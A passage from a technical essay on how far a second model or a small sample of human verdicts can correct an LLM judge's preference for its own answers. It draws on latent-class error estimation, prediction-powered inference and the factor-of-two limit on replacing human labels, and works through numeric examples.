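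A newer teacher might also pass on a different preference. In *Judging the Judges*, two Gemini models and Llama favoured expanded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude favoured concise ones. A student that learned this preference for concision could gain accuracy on tests like OffsetBias, where extra detail can hide a fault, but lose accuracy on questions where the user needs the detail.

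## How much human labelling a second model can replace

Several of the corrections so far need human verdicts on at least a small sample. A second model's verdicts alone don't remove this need. When the two models disagree, one of them is wrong, but their verdicts don't show which one, and both can be wrong when they agree.

### Three explanations for the same verdicts

The earlier invented example had 1,000 pairs, each including one of the teacher's answers. Both judges picked the teacher's answer in 392.5 pairs on average, and both rejected it in 217.5. Only the teacher picked it in 282.5, and only the auxiliary model in 107.5. The four counts add up to 1,000, so only three are independent, which is too few to determine the five unknowns: how often the teacher's answer is really better, and each judge's error rate on the pairs that answer should win and on those it should lose.

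Very different situations can therefore produce identical counts, even if the judges' errors are independent.

| | As first described | Perfect teacher | Perfect auxiliary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answer is better | 50% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Teacher errs on pairs its answer should lose | 40% | 0% | 56.5% |
| Teacher errs on pairs its answer should win | 5% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Auxiliary model errs on pairs the teacher's answer should lose | 30% | 33.1% | 0% |
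| Auxiliary model errs on pairs the teacher's answer should win | 30% | 41.9% | 0% |

In the second column of figures, the teacher has no bias and the auxiliary model is a poor judge. A million more pairs would make the estimates of the four shares more precise but would not help distinguish between the three explanations.

### Adding more judges

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates the error rates of several observers when the true labels are unknown. The method starts with a guess at each item's true label, such as the majority label, and uses these guesses to estimate each observer's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

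Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns such methods must estimate with the number of independent frequencies available. With R judges giving yes-or-no verdicts, there are 2ᴿ − 1 independent frequencies and 2R + 1 unknowns. Two judges therefore give three frequencies for five unknowns, and three judges give seven frequencies for seven unknowns.

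Three radiologists looked for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The model fitted to their readings estimates that 5.4% of the workers had it, and that the second radiologist missed 36% of real cases, compared with 24% and 25% for the others. The estimated probability that thickening was real is about 6% when only the second radiologist reported it, and 99% when only the other two did.

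Walter and Irwig point out that the same data could arise if the first and third readers shared errors. The second reader might then look worse only because they didn't make those errors. An auxiliary model that disagrees with two judges trained on GPT-4's text could score badly for the same reason.

If the judges' errors can be correlated in any way, three judges give only seven observed frequencies from which to estimate 15 unknowns. Adding judges doesn't help, because the number of possible correlations grows faster than the number of frequencies. Four judges with independent errors would leave six spare frequencies for checking the model's fit, but that check can miss a shared preference.

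Suppose every judge picks the longer answer 90% of the time, whatever its quality, and the judges' exceptions are independent. The model will fit the data perfectly by treating the longer answer as the better one, and will estimate a 10% error rate for each judge. If the longer answer is better only half the time, each judge's true error rate is 50%.

### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a method that needs only two judges. They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis in a school district, where the disease was rare, and in a sanatorium, where it was common. Each population gives three frequencies, for a total of six. If the tests have the same error rates in both places, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two disease rates.

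The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease. It also estimated that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. In a separate study of 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%, so the method worked well here.

A mirror-image solution always exists, in which the sick and healthy groups are swapped and both tests are usually wrong. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the standard test is better than chance, which is usually safe to assume of a judge model too.

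For judges, one population could be pairs that set the teacher's answers against weak rivals, and the other could be pairs that set them against strong rivals. But the teacher's error rates probably differ between the two. When its answer is worse than a weak rival's, the gap is likely to be narrow, so a small preference can change the verdict. The gap is often wider when it loses to a strong rival. Splitting the pairs by subject has a similar problem, since preference leakage was weaker on mathematics than on writing.

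In the hypothetical example below, the teacher wrongly picks its own answer in 60% of the pairs where a weak rival's answer is better and 30% of the pairs where a strong rival's answer is better. The example satisfies all the method's other assumptions.

| | Truth | Hui and Walter's method |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answer is better, weak rivals | 80% | 90% |
| Teacher's answer is better, strong rivals | 30% | 34% |
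| Teacher errs on pairs its answer should lose | 60% and 30% | 26% |
| Teacher errs on pairs its answer should win | 5% | 5% |
| Auxiliary model errs on pairs the teacher's answer should lose | 30% | 30% |
| Auxiliary model errs on pairs the teacher's answer should win | 30% | 34% |

The estimate of the teacher's bias is lower than either true value. But the method reproduces all six frequencies exactly, so the trainer could not detect the error from the data.

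### Bias terms have the same problem

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that statistical corrections for judge bias run into this problem too. They study a model like the one that Katoch and colleagues fitted, with a bias term for a feature of the answers:

P(A beats B) = σ( θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ )

where θ is an answer's quality, x marks a feature such as elaboration, c is the judge's bias towards that feature, and κ is the effect of being shown first. As with the bonus for GPT models in that earlier model, raising the quality of every answer with the feature and lowering c by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

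Changing c made no difference to how well the model fitted 48 sets of real verdicts, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. The order effect doesn't have this problem, because the same two answers can be shown in either order.

Software still returns a value for c because the fitting method favours small parameters, which amounts to assuming that quality is unrelated to the feature. Xu and colleagues found that the correction helped when quality and the feature were weakly correlated, but did harm once the correlation passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. The assumption is false if the feature is "written by the teacher" and the teacher is strong.

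One solution is to present the same content with and without the feature. This keeps the quality fixed while the feature changes, so the verdicts contain information about c. A trainer could do the same with the teacher's style, if rewriting preserves the content. This would measure a preference for the style, but not for the teacher's reasoning or its characteristic mistakes.

The other way is to check the correction against a few trusted labels. With at least 10 labels, the test that Xu and colleagues propose never switched on a harmful correction in 6,000 simulated decisions, but their sample can rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

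### What a few human verdicts add

Human verdicts on a random sample can distinguish between the three explanations in the first table. If the original description is right, the teacher is wrong on 22.5% of all pairs. It would then have only a 0.6% chance of making no errors on 20 random pairs, so 20 human verdicts would nearly always expose a teacher that only looked perfect, though measuring the bias precisely takes more verdicts.

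One approach estimates the judge's error rates from the sample and works backwards. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*:

true share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

p is how often the judge picks the teacher's answer, q₁ is how often it picks that answer when the answer is better, and q₀ is how often it rejects that answer when the answer is worse. In the example, the formula gives the correct value, (0.675 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.5.

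*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁. In one example with q₀ = 0.7, q₁ = 0.9 and p = 0.3, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human labels. The correction still works if good answers become more or less common, as long as q₀ and q₁ stay the same. It therefore has the same weakness as Hui and Walter's method when the human sample comes from one set of rivals and the test from another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses this by allowing error rates to vary between groups of outputs.

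Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, doesn't need the error rates. If Y is the human verdict and f is the judge's, both written as 0 or 1, the estimate is

(judge's mean on N pairs) + (mean of Y − f on n human-labelled pairs)

The second term measures the judge's average error and removes it. As long as both samples come at random from the same source, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Its variance is

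Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Suppose the teacher judges 10,000 pairs and picks its own answer in 67.5% of them. On another 200 pairs, people pick the teacher's answer 100 times and the teacher picks it 135 times. The average difference is −0.175, so the estimated rate at which people would pick the teacher's answer in the 10,000 pairs is 0.675 − 0.175 = 0.5.

With Var(f) = 0.219 and Var(Y − f) = 0.194, the standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 from the 200 human verdicts alone, so the 10,000 machine verdicts add very little. A better version gives the judge's verdicts only partial weight, which *PPI++* (2023) chooses automatically. Here the best weight is 0.61, which lowers the standard error to 2.9 points, the same as 302 human verdicts alone would give.

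The table extends the example to an unlimited supply of machine verdicts and adds the auxiliary model.

| Machine verdicts used | What 200 human verdicts are worth |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Auxiliary model's only | 238 |
| Teacher's only | 305 |
| Both, with independent errors | 343 |
| Both, with a correlation of 0.5 on pairs the teacher's answer should lose | 314 |

The teacher is more useful than the auxiliary model here, even though only the teacher is biased in its own favour. Human verdicts can remove the average bias, so a judge's usefulness depends on how closely its verdicts track the human ones. Adding the auxiliary model to the teacher replaces 38 human verdicts if its errors are independent of the teacher's, and 9 if they are correlated at a realistic level.

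### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general limit on these savings. They consider the task of estimating a model's average score, where each item's true score is 0 or 1. There are n randomly chosen items with true scores, and any number with a judge's scores, also 0 or 1. For any unbiased estimate that doesn't use information about the individual prompts, the judge can multiply the effective number of true scores by at most

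1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. The weighted version of prediction-powered inference reaches this limit when machine verdicts are unlimited.

They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Under those conditions, the judge can replace at most half of the human labels.

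Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. In a favourable case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, which limits ρ² to 0.44 and the factor to 1.8. The factor approaches 2 only as both models approach perfect accuracy.

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the evaluated model can replace more human labels. If it makes a fraction ε as many mistakes, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε, so a judge with half as many mistakes could at best reduce that number to a quarter. A judge is most likely to make fewer mistakes than the model when judging is much easier than doing the task.

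In tests by Dorner and colleagues, yes-or-no judges reduced the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's reduction was below a factor of two for every model it judged. Letting judges report a probability helped somewhat, and Llama-3.1-405B's reduction slightly exceeded a factor of two when it judged a model that was 5% less accurate.

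A model can agree with people on most pairs and still replace few human labels. In the Chatbot Arena data of Wataoka and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with voters on 88% of the pairs that included its own answers. But it picked its own answer so often that the squared correlation between its verdicts and the votes, ρ², is only 0.16. Adding its verdicts to 1,000 human votes would give about the same precision as 1,200 human votes alone.

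Newer judges don't necessarily predict human preferences better. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of comparisons in an Arena dataset. If both answers win equally often and the errors are balanced, that reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of only 1.16. The paper's method trains a classifier to predict where GPT-5.2 will agree with people. Because this uses information about the individual comparisons, the theorem doesn't strictly apply. A simpler way to use such information is to divide the items into groups and correct each group separately, but Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely gained more than a factor of two when the evaluated models were strong.

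### Training a judge is a different problem

The theorem limits how precisely a trainer can measure an average, but it doesn't limit how good a student judge can become. A student can be more accurate than its training labels if their errors are random, because it learns the general pattern and the errors partly cancel. AGDe-Judge could therefore work without any new human labels if the auxiliary model's errors differ from the teacher's.

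The theorem matters when the trainer checks whether training worked. If a student is right 80% of the time, measuring its accuracy with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 400 human verdicts. A testing model no more accurate than the student could reduce that to 200 at best. A student more accurate than every available testing model would be the hardest to check with few human verdicts.

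Prediction-powered inference can also correct the fitting of some models, such as a logistic regression that predicts verdicts from a few measured features. The method's guarantee covers convex losses, for which any local minimum is also a global minimum. A language model's training loss isn't convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a student like Mistral.

### When every auxiliary model is weaker

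If the teacher is the best model available, any auxiliary model will be less accurate, but it can still improve the training data. Keeping only the verdicts on which the two models agree lowers the share of errors whenever the auxiliary model agrees with a smaller fraction of the teacher's wrong verdicts than of its right ones.

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of some group of pairs and the auxiliary model on 30%. If their errors are independent, the auxiliary model agrees with 30% of the teacher's wrong verdicts (u = 0.3) and 70% of its correct ones (v = 0.7), so the error rate among the agreed verdicts falls to 4.5%. But if the auxiliary model makes all of the teacher's mistakes and some of its own, u = 1 and v = 0.78. Discarding the disagreements then removes only correct teacher verdicts, and the error rate rises to 12.5%.

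The second case is a real danger. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that a more accurate classifier is mostly right wherever a less accurate one is right. A weaker auxiliary model is more promising when the teacher's mistakes come from a preference rather than the difficulty of the task. It may correctly judge that a plain answer meets a simple request even if it couldn't write the teacher's best answers. It can also help with narrower jobs, such as running code against tests or checking whether an answer covers each part of the question.

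A weaker model can also introduce a bias that looks like a correction. Kim and colleagues used each model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones, because it couldn't give credit for a right answer to a question it had got wrong. An auxiliary model with this fault would reject some of the teacher's best answers, and the teacher's win rate would fall just as it would if the auxiliary model were removing favouritism.

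Weaker models may also have stronger biases. Xu and colleagues tested 15 judges on answers built from true and false statements, some with added phrases that sounded authoritative but contained no information. Several cheap judges favoured these more elaborate answers, but the leading models didn't. A cheap auxiliary model could therefore add a preference for elaboration that was absent from the verdicts of a leading 2026 teacher.

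Disagreements also become less informative as the teacher improves. In the original example, the teacher is wrong in about half of the disputed pairs where it picked its own answer. If its answers were really better in 80% of all pairs and the error rates stayed the same, it would be wrong in only a fifth of those disputed pairs. Dropping them would remove 56 wrong verdicts and 228 correct ones from every 1,000 pairs.

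Estimating u also takes more human labels when the teacher makes fewer mistakes, because those mistakes have to be found first. To find 50 of them, people would have to label about 500 random pairs if the teacher is wrong on 10%, and about 2,500 if it is wrong on 2%. With 50 mistakes, the standard error of the estimate could still be as high as 7 percentage points.
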